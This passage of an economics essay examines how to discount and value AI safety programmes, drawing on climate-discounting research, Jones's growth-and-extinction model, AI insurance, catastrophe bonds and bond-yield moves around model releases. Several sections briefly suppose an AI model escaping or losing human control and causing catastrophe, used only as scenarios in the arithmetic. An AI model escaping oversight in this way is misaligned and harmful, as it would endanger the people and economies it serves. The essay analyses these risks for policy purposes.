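They also point out that a higher beta raises the expected benefit, because a benefit that moves with consumption grows as the economy grows. Suppose two projects would each pay 1 unit in fifty years if consumption stayed at today's level. The fixed project has a beta of 0 and pays 1 unit whatever happens. The proportional project has a beta of 1 and pays in proportion to consumption. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percent, the proportional project's expected payoff is 2.83 units. With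 γ at 2, its discount rate is 0.32 percentage points higher than the fixed project's, which lowers its present value by 15 percent over fifty years, but it is still worth 2.4 times as much as the fixed project.

Dietz and colleagues conclude that the larger benefit outweighs the higher discount rate, even with a γ of 10. By the same arithmetic, however, that conclusion fails when the extra return exceeds about 2.1 points a year. At the market figure of 5 points, discounting for risk removes 92 percent of the proportional project's value, and the project is worth less than a quarter as much as the fixed one. The conclusion therefore holds in models where risk comes from ordinary fluctuations, but not at the market premium that Dietz and colleagues favour for discounting.

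It also compares projects that would have the same benefit if the economy did not grow. If two projects have the same expected benefit, the one with the higher beta is always worth less. In practice, this means estimating the benefit across the same uncertain futures that justify the discount rate. Prest (2023), in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*, finds that analysts often calculate damage from a single growth forecast and then add a risk premium to the discount rate. Suppose average growth over the next eighty years will be 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Damage proportional to consumption is then 38 percent higher on average than it would be at exactly 2 percent growth, because the fastest-growing futures contribute so much. An analyst who raises the discount rate for this uncertainty but leaves out the 38 percent undervalues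 the project.

### When the damage is the main uncertainty

*Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner 2019) treats cutting emissions as insurance. In the model, consumption would grow at a known rate without climate change, but people don't know how much harm warming will do. They learn more at several dates between 2015 and 2300. The right carbon price is the expected damage, discounted at the risk-free rate, plus a premium because the damage is worst when people are poorest. When people are more averse to risk, today's carbon price is higher and the premium makes up more of it.

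Most climate models cannot produce this result because they use one number, γ, to set both how averse people are to risk and how heavily they discount a richer future. Raising γ increases both, and in this model the heavier discounting drives today's carbon price almost to zero. Daniel and colleagues use a separate number for each and hold the interest rate at 3.11 percent.

"Declining CO2 Price Paths" finds that the carbon price should start high and fall over time, as people learn how bad the damage is and cutting emissions becomes cheaper. Delay is harmful because bad news that comes late leaves less time to respond. Doing nothing for the first five years is as harmful as losing 11 percent of consumption in each of those years, and doing nothing for ten years is as harmful as losing 23 percent in each.

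Because the model treats growth as known in advance, its beta was very unlikely to be positive. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, update the model with newer climate data and also find strong support for early emissions cuts, but they too assume a known growth rate. These results show how much insurance is worth if damage is the main uncertainty, but they are not evidence that damage is the main uncertainty.

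*The Climate Risk Premium* (Lemoine, 2021) finds that uncertainty about growth, warming and damage together raises the value of cutting emissions by more than 20 percent. Lemoine explains that this can happen even when beta is positive, because uncertainty about future consumption makes people want to save more, and cutting emissions is a form of saving. If γ is above 1, this motive outweighs the drawback that the benefits are larger when people are richer. Lemoine also argues that other models overstate the beta, because each additional ton of carbon dioxide traps less heat than the one before, so a cut prevents less warming in a rich world with high emissions than in a poor one.

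### Fast and slow AI

For AI, the corresponding uncertainties are how fast the technology advances and whether people keep it under control. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) links the two by assuming that the futures in which AI could raise living standards most are also those in which it seems most likely to threaten human survival. He considers this plausible but offers no data to support it.

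Suppose consumption is 100 today. Over the next ten years it grows by 10 percent a year if AI advances fast and by 2 percent if it advances slowly, the growth rates Jones uses. If people lose control of AI, they lose 30 percent of their consumption in year ten. The table shows what an extra unit of consumption is worth in each of the four possible futures when γ is 2 and an extra unit today is worth 1.

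| Future | Consumption in year ten | Value of an extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, controlled | 259 | 0.15 |
| Fast, not controlled | 182 | 0.30 |
| Slow, controlled | 122 | 0.67 |
| Slow, not controlled | 85 | 1.37 |

Suppose fast and slow AI are equally likely, and the probability of a catastrophe is 2 percent. If only fast AI can cause one, averting it raises consumption from 182 to 259, and the restored units are worth 0.21 each on average. A unit that people receive in all futures is worth 0.41. The risk multiplier is 0.21 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.5, so beta is positive. People would pay only about half the expected loss to avert the catastrophe, because even its victims are much richer than people in the slow futures.

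If a catastrophe can come only from slow AI, for example because companies rely on mediocre systems to run power grids, averting it raises consumption from 85 to 122. Each restored unit is worth 0.96, and the multiplier is 2.3. Beta is negative, as expected from the comparison with insurance.

A programme that lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point averts an expected loss of 0.78 units in the fast case and 0.37 units in the slow one. People would value these as much as 0.40 and 0.83 guaranteed units, respectively. An analyst could easily make the mistake that Prest describes by taking 30 percent of today's consumption as the loss and then applying the multiplier for fast AI, which would give 0.15 guaranteed units instead of 0.40.

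The sign of beta can also change with the severity of the catastrophe. If losing control of fast AI reduced consumption from 259 to 50, the multiplier would be 1.6. In this example, beta turns negative once the catastrophe destroys about two-thirds of consumption, which leaves people roughly a tenth poorer than they are today.

Uncertainty about the speed of AI matters as much as the speed itself. The next table uses the same 30 percent loss and 2 percent probability of catastrophe, and assumes that only fast AI is dangerous.

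| Probability that AI advances fast | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.4 |

If everyone knows that AI will advance fast, consumption can be low only because of a catastrophe, and safety work is insurance again. The multiplier would also be 1.4 if everyone knew that AI would advance slowly and could cause the same catastrophe. The positive beta comes from the chance of a slow future, where people would need the money more. As people become more certain of fast growth, the beta of the same programme can go from positive to negative.

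For the programme before the board, the $10 billion loss is too small to change national consumption, so only the speed of AI matters. Suppose fast and slow AI are equally likely. If the danger exists only in fast futures, an expected benefit of $100 million in year ten is worth a guaranteed $36 million that year, and the $50 million programme would fail at any positive discount rate. If the danger exists only in slow futures, the benefit is worth a guaranteed $164 million, and the programme would pass even at a 9 percent discount rate. These cases are extreme because the gap between 2 and 10 percent growth is very large and a real danger would probably exist in both kinds of future.

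### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones studies a catastrophe that kills everyone, so no consumption is left on which to base a multiplier. He starts from the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, or six times average consumption. In his first model, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times consumption, when a 1 percent risk of dying exactly offsets 10 percent growth.

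| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, society should not use the technology at all, at any of the three values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. The results for γ above 1 reflect how little extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich. In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the technology. With γ at 2, people would accept a risk of at most 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth, and only 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, they would accept 29 percent for 10 percent growth, because longer lives do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

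Jones's assumptions imply a strongly positive beta for preventing extinction. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth about 44 years of today's average consumption in the fast future of the earlier example and 9 in the slow future. Consumption is about twice as high in the fast future and the benefit almost five times as high, which gives a beta of about 2.1. But an extra unit of consumption is worth 4.5 times as much in the slow future, which nearly offsets the difference in benefits. Seen from today, saving a year of life is worth 7 percent more in the fast future than in the slow one.

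This is close to a special case that Prest identifies, in which beta equals γ and uncertainty about growth doesn't affect the project's value. An analyst who discounted at a rate suited to a beta of 2 while valuing lives at today's figure would greatly undervalue the programme. Jones leaves out spending that makes AI safer but covers it in a later paper.

### Evidence that would settle the sign

The most useful number would be the share of preventable catastrophes that occur in fast futures. In the example with a 30 percent loss and equal chances of fast and slow AI, beta is positive if that share is above about 55 percent. Forecasters could estimate this share by giving separate probabilities of catastrophe for a decade of very fast growth and a decade of ordinary growth, since a single overall probability isn't enough to determine the sign of beta.

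Jones assumes that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, but other relationships are possible. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes research in which faster technological progress lowers the risk to human survival, or at least does not raise it, because safety improvements also arrive sooner. Tests of successive AI models could provide evidence on this if they measured whether safeguards fail more or less often as the models become more capable.

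Beta also depends on when growth arrives. A company can train a dangerous model long before other businesses have reorganised to use it. If the model escaped control then, the catastrophe would strike an economy no richer than today's, despite rapid technical progress, and beta would be negative. Data on the delay between a new capability and its effect on national output would show how likely this is.

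The answer also depends on whose consumption the analyst measures. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), an article that AI agents wrote from Chen's outline, gives an example in which a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's by a quarter, because the owners of AI take a larger share. With Chen's γ of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before the advance. Based on total consumption, the figure would be 0.2. Safety work that pays off in such futures would appear to have a positive beta in national statistics, although most people would value it as insurance.

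The sign of beta can differ between safety programmes. Research on controlling systems far more capable than today's is useful mainly if AI advances fast, whereas backups for power grids and payment systems would also help in a slow future. An analyst can avoid choosing a beta for either by valuing the benefit separately in each future. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) does this for climate damage, using a discount rate that rises and falls with growth in each simulated future.

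## What market prices can and cannot say about an AI catastrophe

For some losses, market prices may help a board that cannot tell whether a safety programme's beta is positive or negative. If a model's failure could cost its developer $10 billion in damages, the developer's share price falls as soon as investors take the danger seriously. Prices are less informative about a worse catastrophe that investors survive, because it could destroy things that nobody trades, such as future wages or health, and about extinction, which would leave no investors.

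The board can also use a price to learn how much investors will pay for a payout after a catastrophe, but not how likely they think the catastrophe is. Suppose a claim that pays $100 after a particular catastrophe sells for $10. Investors may think the catastrophe has a 10 percent probability and that a dollar will matter as much afterwards as it does now, or they may think it has a 2 percent probability and that a dollar will matter five times as much. The price depends on the product of these two numbers, so nobody can work out one without knowing the other.

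### Why avoiding extinction has no market price

Finance theory normally assumes that the stochastic discount factor is above zero in every future, because otherwise investors could get a chance of receiving money without paying for it. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, explain why extinction is an exception. Nobody would be alive to receive a payment after extinction, so nobody would give up anything today to secure it, and the discount factor in that future is therefore zero.

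The table compares extinction with a catastrophe that halves everyone's consumption. Each has a 1 percent probability next year, γ is 3, and the bond pays in full as long as anyone is alive. For simplicity, people are not impatient and the economy does not grow.

| Asset | Price with no danger | Price with a 1% chance of halving | Price with a 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond that pays $100 | $100 | $107 | $99 |
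| Share of total consumption, worth $100 in a normal year | $100 | $103 | $99 |
| Claim that pays $100 only after the catastrophe | $0 | $8 | $0 |

The chance of halving makes bonds more valuable, because they pay when people are poor, and it makes shares cheaper relative to bonds. Extinction lowers both prices by the same 1 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that extinction would bring the return on both shares and bonds to −100 percent, so it cannot help explain why shares earn more. The claim on extinction is worth nothing at any probability, so even a perfectly efficient market in such claims would reveal nothing about the danger.

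Bond yields could still be evidence of how likely investors think extinction is. In the table, the danger lowers the bond's price by 1 percent and so raises its yield by about 1 percentage point. But the yield doesn't show how much people would pay to survive. Suppose a medical advance made every year of life far more enjoyable without changing how much an extra dollar mattered. People would then pay more to prevent extinction because they would value their lives more. Bond and share prices would stay the same, because they depend only on how people compare a dollar in one future with a dollar in another.

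Share prices would rise if a programme made extinction less likely. With γ at 1 and impatience at 3 percent a year, a claim on all future consumption is worth about 25 years of consumption when the hazard rate is 1 percent, and 29 years when it is 0.5 percent. The claim is worth more because its holders are more likely to collect the dividends, regardless of how bad extinction would be. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the discount factor is zero in extinction and also zero if AI makes everyone so rich that an extra dollar is useless, so the best possible outcome and the worst have the same effect on every price.

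### Catastrophes that no traded asset tracks

If a catastrophe leaves survivors, an extra dollar is worth something afterwards, and probably a lot, but we may not be able to infer how much from the prices of existing assets. Economists call markets incomplete when investors cannot trade a separate claim on every possible future. Andrews and Farboodi note that when markets are incomplete, several discount factors can fit the prices of all traded assets.

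Suppose next year has a 90 percent chance of being normal, an 8 percent chance of a recession and a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that destroys many people's wages. A share costs $100 today and pays $110 in a normal year and $60 in a recession or catastrophe. A bond costs $99 and pays $100 whatever happens. The expected returns, 5 percent on the share and 1 percent on the bond, look ordinary. Each row of the next table fits both prices exactly.

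| Value of an extra dollar in a recession | Value of an extra dollar in the AI catastrophe | Price of $100 paid only in the catastrophe | Discount rate for that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 0.5 | $1 | 100% |
| 1.98 | 1 | $2 | 0% |
| 1.73 | 2 | $4 | −50% |
| 0.98 | 5 | $10 | −80% |

The share and the bond each pay the same amount in a recession as in the catastrophe, so their prices reveal only the combined value of money in the two futures. They are consistent with any price for the claim from zero to $17.80. An analyst can choose among the rows by estimating how much poorer the catastrophe would leave people, which is the approach behind the risk multiplier, but the resulting discount rate comes from the analyst's judgement rather than the market.

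The rows could also describe different people in the same economy. Someone who lives on wages might value a dollar in the catastrophe at 5, while someone who owns a large stake in an AI company might value it at 0.5. They could trade shares and bonds until they agreed on the prices of both, and still disagree tenfold about the value of a claim on that dollar, which neither can buy.

Analysts cannot estimate the missing number from historical data either. They calculate a software company's beta from years of share returns, but nobody has traded claims on averted AI losses. Even if such claims had traded for ten years, with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, there would be an 82 percent chance that the record contained no catastrophe. The beta of AI companies' shares is easy to calculate, but it measures how their profits move with the market, and averted losses may move quite differently.

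### AI insurance in 2026

An insurance policy that paid out after an AI catastrophe would provide the kind of price that is missing, but insurers have mostly been moving away from covering harm from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions with an edition date of January 2026. One of them removes bodily injury, property damage and other harm connected with generative AI from a business's general liability cover, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. The exclusion's definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images or code.

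It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. In July, a Verisk vice president quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported high interest but did not know how many insurers had adopted them. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through both general and professional liability policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build up a market for AI cover.

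Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover some of the harm it causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on how to insure AI agents, finds that insurers have mostly not charged for this exposure. We can therefore infer little about AI risk from a business's premium, even where the insurer would have to pay for the harm.

The largest developers cannot buy as much insurance as they might need. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned future shareholders that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can pay. The company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

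Insurers could refuse to cover an AI catastrophe even if they put the risk at one in a thousand, so a refusal does not show that they think the catastrophe is likely. They set premiums from past claims, and AI has produced few. They also need their customers' losses to occur at different times, but thousands of those customers may rely on the same few models.

If insurers did sell such cover, premiums would reflect only losses that a court could make somebody pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that liability law works poorly for harm that is spread thinly over many people, appears after a long delay or has no clear cause. A slow loss of wages across the economy has all three features.

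For the largest losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests copying the American system for nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about $13 billion more, and the government pays the rest. This could make insurance available, but officials rather than investors would set the price of the government's share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that prediction markets might help officials set it, though it considers these markets far from ready. Prediction markets could not help price the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to collect on a winning bet.

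### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds let investors take on risks that are too large for insurers. Investors put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment, called the coupon, from whoever wants protection. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. These bonds have covered hurricanes, earthquakes and some cyberattacks.

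AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI disasters. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of the fund each year and would want another four to six times that amount for taking the risk, so the coupon would be 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the fund could hold $350 million to $500 million. Part of each developer's coupon would depend on an independent rating of its safety practices, so companies with better ratings would pay less.

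Reading the coupon as a probability would overstate the danger by a factor of five to seven. It would be just as wrong to attribute the whole multiple to the higher value of a dollar after the disaster. With γ at 3, a dollar becomes five to seven times as valuable only if consumption falls by 42 to 48 percent, and a disaster just large enough to empty the fund would not reduce consumption that much. Most of the multiple would have to compensate investors for other things, such as the difficulty of estimating the 2 percent. AI Frontiers notes that investors in existing catastrophe bonds also demand more when a risk is new or hard to model.

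The bond would price part of the programme the board is considering. Suppose the fund holds $500 million, a catastrophe would empty it, and the coupon stays at five to seven times the expected loss. Lowering the probability from 3 to 2 percent would save $25 million to $35 million in coupon payments that year. But the whole loss is $10 billion, so 95 percent of the expected benefit comes from damage that the bond does not cover. A $1 trillion catastrophe would empty the fund just as a $500 million one would, so we could not tell from the coupon which loss investors feared.

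AI Frontiers also expects a serious AI disaster to push down the shares of AI companies, so AI catastrophe bonds would lose money at a bad time for many investors. Hurricane bonds mostly do not have this drawback. If the market for AI catastrophe bonds grew, an analyst could compare their coupons with those on hurricane bonds with the same expected loss. The difference would give a first hint of the beta of AI disasters, although some of it would reflect investors' unfamiliarity with AI risk.

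No market for these bonds exists yet because, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), nobody agrees on a trigger, the measurable event that would release the money. A model provider could suffer an outage or withdraw a model without causing much insured damage, and serious damage could occur without either event. This weakens AI Frontiers' suggestion that a failure to sell the bonds would indicate greater danger than developers admit, since investors might simply not trust the trigger.

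They are more interested in insuring data centres. A former Credit Suisse team plans to raise about $1 billion for this and expects returns above 15 percent (Insurance Journal, *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Insurance Risk*, 2026). Those returns will reflect the risks to data centres but not the harm that the models inside them might do.

### Interest rates as a forecast of advanced AI

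Payments on government bonds don't depend on a trigger event, and investors trade these bonds in enormous quantities. Chow and colleagues argue that bond yields should rise well before advanced AI arrives, whether it turns out well or badly, because people save less if they expect to be much richer or dead.

With γ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent a year, annual growth of 1 percent implies a safe interest rate of 2 percent after inflation. Growth of 30 percent, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, implies a rate of 31 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 1 percent would add about 1 percentage point to the rate. A high rate therefore would not show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction.

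In data from up to 89 countries, when professional forecasts of growth rose by 1 percentage point, the real interest rate rose by about half a point on average. The relationship was statistically reliable, but changes in expected growth explained a tenth or less of the changes in interest rates. No forecast in the data came close to 30 percent growth, so the estimate may not apply to transformative AI.

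The evidence that people would save less if they expected extinction comes from studies of individuals whose own life expectancy changed. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Expecting extinction could reduce saving more than these studies suggest, because people who expect only their own death may still save for their children.

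In a post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

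Low rates have other possible explanations. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about growth makes people save more, which pushes rates down. Growth also may not reduce the value of an extra dollar if people care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours, or if AI keeps creating new things worth buying. In these last two cases, a fear of extinction would still raise rates, so low rates are somewhat better evidence against that fear than against fast growth.

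### Bond yields around 30 model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi therefore looked at how yields changed around the release of new AI models. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall often began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

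Bond yields move for many reasons, so the economists checked how often chance alone would produce such a result. In one test, they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. In another, they kept the release dates but shifted the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test accounts for companies timing their releases in response to one another, but it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 because it needs later data for comparison.

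They also divided the releases by how forecasters reacted on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The table gives the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance, adjusted for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
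|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 with faster forecasts | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 with faster forecasts | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with slower forecasts | Random dates | 98% | 74% |
| 13 with slower forecasts | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and for releases that made AI seem closer, but weak for all 30 releases together over the longer period. Dropping any single release makes little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes the results statistically insignificant. The fall in long-term yields remained when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for other economic news, and when they compared releases with dates such as central bank meetings and Treasury auctions.

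Comparing two kinds of Treasury bond also tests whether a changing fear of extinction could explain all the price changes around the releases. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so the ratio of their prices does not depend on how likely extinction is. The ratio rose around the releases for maturities of nine years or more, so something else must have changed too, possibly expectations of inflation.

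Under a standard model with γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited wealth) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 or 2.93 points. Either change is an odd reaction to news that AI is advancing quickly.

The fall of 2.93 points is especially hard to believe. A probability cannot fall below zero, so unless other news raised it between releases, investors in late 2022 must have put the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited wealth at 2.9 percent or more for the distant years the model covers. Over thirty such years, that amounts to a 59 percent chance. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible and turn to other explanations.

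### Rival explanations for the falling yields

The pattern may have little to do with the speed of AI progress. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, 23 of them open models that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases but rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The statistical evidence for the rise was weaker than for the difference between the two groups. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference based on whether the forecast arrival of general AI had moved closer, the division that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi.

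Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely or to lead more companies to borrow. After adding 14 open releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, Andrews and Farboodi still found, though with less statistical confidence, that yields fell around the releases that made AI seem closer.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that good news about AI makes government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, which rises only slightly. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt and, if markets fully priced this in, lower yields by about 0.7 points. At that rate, investors would have to expect only about 0.013 points of extra growth a year to explain the 0.09-point fall in yields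 reported around 17 releases. That change in beliefs is far smaller than the standard model requires, and it is in the expected direction.

But if investors had become less worried about the government's finances, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of this insurance around the releases. They looked only at five-year contracts, but five-year bond yields had fallen too.

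AI may also enrich some investors and threaten others. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, the safe rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6 to over 20 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi explain that wealth in this model shifts to people who own risky assets. Those who hold safe bonds may expect lower wages, so they save more and accept a lower return. Andrews and Farboodi also describe a model by Ricardo Caballero in which the gains go to wealthy people who save much of what they receive, which lowers interest rates without making anyone expect to be poorer.

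The value of a safety programme depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. A fall of 0.1 points in a safe rate of 4.94 percent adds about $0.6 million to the present value of a $100 million benefit in ten years. But if Maresca's economy became real, a programme with a beta of 0 would have a discount rate near zero, and the $100 million would keep almost all its value. With a beta of 1, the rate would be at least 20 percent and the same benefit would be worth $16 million or less. The choice of beta would matter far more at those market prices, but the prices would not help anyone to make it.

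None of the explanations shows why yields fell around good news for AI progress but did not rise around bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news was not bad. Forecasters' confidence that human-level AI would arrive before 2040 still rose slightly, on average, around the 13 releases that made general AI seem further away.

### AI shares as a hedge

The high prices of AI companies' shares could reflect fear as well as optimism. Chen models households who worry that a sudden advance in AI will take away much of their income. They want to own the companies that would gain from it, but founders and early investors hold much of that wealth privately. Publicly traded AI shares are the best protection available, so households bid up their prices.

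With a 1 percent yearly chance of such an advance and no risk of extinction, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. Chen's article compares this with the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, which has risen about 50 percent more than the wider market since 2015. The comparison is only suggestive, because faster profit growth could explain much of the difference.

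AI agents did most of the work on the article, and Chen lists several flaws in it. The agents missed relevant research, including Andrews and Farboodi's, and some of the automated checks still failed. One of the article's three main propositions, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written because Chen's instructions left extinction risk in that part of the model. The share prices above do not depend on that proposition.

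The article also errs by setting consumption to zero after extinction, which would make an extra dollar infinitely valuable under the model's own formula. Chen notes that consumption should be undefined instead. The calculations avoid the problem because they treat every payoff after extinction as worthless, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero.

In the model, if a fifth of the sudden advances would kill everyone, AI shares fall from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends and other shares from 13.3 to 12.0. AI shares lose more because they are especially valuable if households survive but become poorer, and extinction makes that outcome less likely. As the risk of extinction grows, investors pay less for the protection AI shares offer, even though preventing extinction becomes more valuable.

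## Market returns as the cost of spending on safety now

The main argument for discounting safety work at a market rate is that market returns measure what the money for a safety programme could earn elsewhere, even though we can learn little from market prices about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. Economists and lawyers have developed this argument most fully for climate change, where people today also pay to protect people in the future.

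### The case for market rates

Gollier (2012), in *The debate on discounting*, quotes the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach, who argue that choosing any project with a return below the market's "throws away resources". Suppose a climate project costs $1 today and is worth $10 to people a hundred years from now. It easily passes a cost-benefit test at 1.4 percent, the rate in the *Stern Review*, because it needs to return only $4. But $1 invested at a market return of 5.5 percent would grow to $211, which people a century from now would much prefer to the project's $10.

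This argument holds even for someone who cares about future people as much as about the living, and that concern gives them a stronger reason to leave future people the larger sum.

In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) ran his climate model with three sets of assumptions to test how much the Stern Review's advice depended on its near-zero rate of impatience.

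| Impatience | Relative risk aversion (γ) | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, slowly declining | 1 | $17 |
| 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 |

With impatience at 0.1 percent and γ at 2.25, the model weights future people almost the same as living ones, but its recommended carbon price is nearly the same as with impatience at 3 percent. The higher γ brings the model's return on capital back in line with market returns. The carbon price therefore depends mainly on that return and much less on impatience.

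Nordhaus also points out that the Review's assumptions would justify much more saving of every kind. The world's net saving rate would nearly double, and people would have to consume about $6 trillion less a year for the benefit of people far richer than themselves. The Review forecasts that average consumption will rise from $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200, or to $81,000 with severe climate damage.

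A near-zero rate also makes today's decisions depend on guesses about the distant future. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a quirk of the climate will reduce output by 0.01 percent every year from 2200. Nordhaus calculates that the Review's method would justify paying about $1 trillion now to remove that chance. The same objection applies to safety work justified by its effects centuries from now, but hardly to a programme that averts a loss in year ten.

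### Whether the future would receive the money

The strength of the argument depends on which market return the analyst uses. *Discounting Sunstein* (Quiggin, 2008) criticises Weisbach and the law professor Cass Sunstein for comparing an ethical rate of 1.4 percent with a market rate of 5.5 percent. The market rate includes the reward for owning risky shares. In August 2008 the ten-year US Treasury bond, a safe asset, yielded 3.84 percent, or about 1.3 percent after the inflation Quiggin expected, which is almost the same as the ethical rate.

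Gollier reports that between 1900 and 2006, American shares returned 6.6 percent a year after inflation, ten-year government bonds 1.9 percent and Treasury bills 1.0 percent. With γ at 2 and growth at 2 percent, the usual ethical formula gives a discount rate of 4 percent, or 3.5 percent after an adjustment for uncertain growth. Both rates are higher than the returns on bonds and bills, so someone who discounts a safe project at the market rate should invest more for the future than someone who uses the formula.

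The source of the money also matters. Gollier accepts the opportunity-cost argument when a project displaces productive investment, as when an AI company pays for safety tests by postponing a profitable data centre. But if a ministry taxes households that would have spent the money on consumption, no investment is displaced. The ministry then has to compare what people lose today with what others gain later, and market returns alone are not enough to make that comparison.

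Supporters of market rates sometimes reply that a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers. The Mercatus Center explains that this standard, which underlies the social opportunity cost method of discounting, doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation. Future people can't demand it because they can't sign contracts with people alive today.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) respond to Posner and Weisbach in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*. They would derive the discount rate from a social welfare objective, a rule for weighing the wellbeing of everyone affected, and they argue that this approach also accounts for opportunity costs. For the climate project, a rate of 1.4 percent makes the $10 return worth $2.49 today, while the $211 from the market is worth $53. An analyst using this low rate would still choose the market investment if people would leave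 the proceeds to future generations. If they would not, rejecting the project would leave future generations with neither sum.

Fleurbaey and Zuber go further and argue that the discount rate for long-term climate policy may be negative, partly because future growth is uncertain. Suppose consumption is equally likely to grow by 2 percent a year for a century or to shrink by 1 percent a year, γ is 2 and people are not impatient. A guaranteed extra unit of consumption in year 100 is worth 0.02 units today if the economy grows and 7.5 if it shrinks. The average is about 3.7, which implies a discount rate of −1.3 percent. Because almost all of this value comes from the case where the economy shrinks, Fleurbaey and Zuber conclude that the long-run rate should be based mainly on the worst case for the most disadvantaged people.

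An investment fund is a fair alternative to prevention only if it would keep its value in that worst case. It probably would here, because a $10 billion loss would leave financial markets and most shareholders' other wealth intact. So the board can reasonably compare the proposed programme with investing the $50 million, once it adjusts both for risk.

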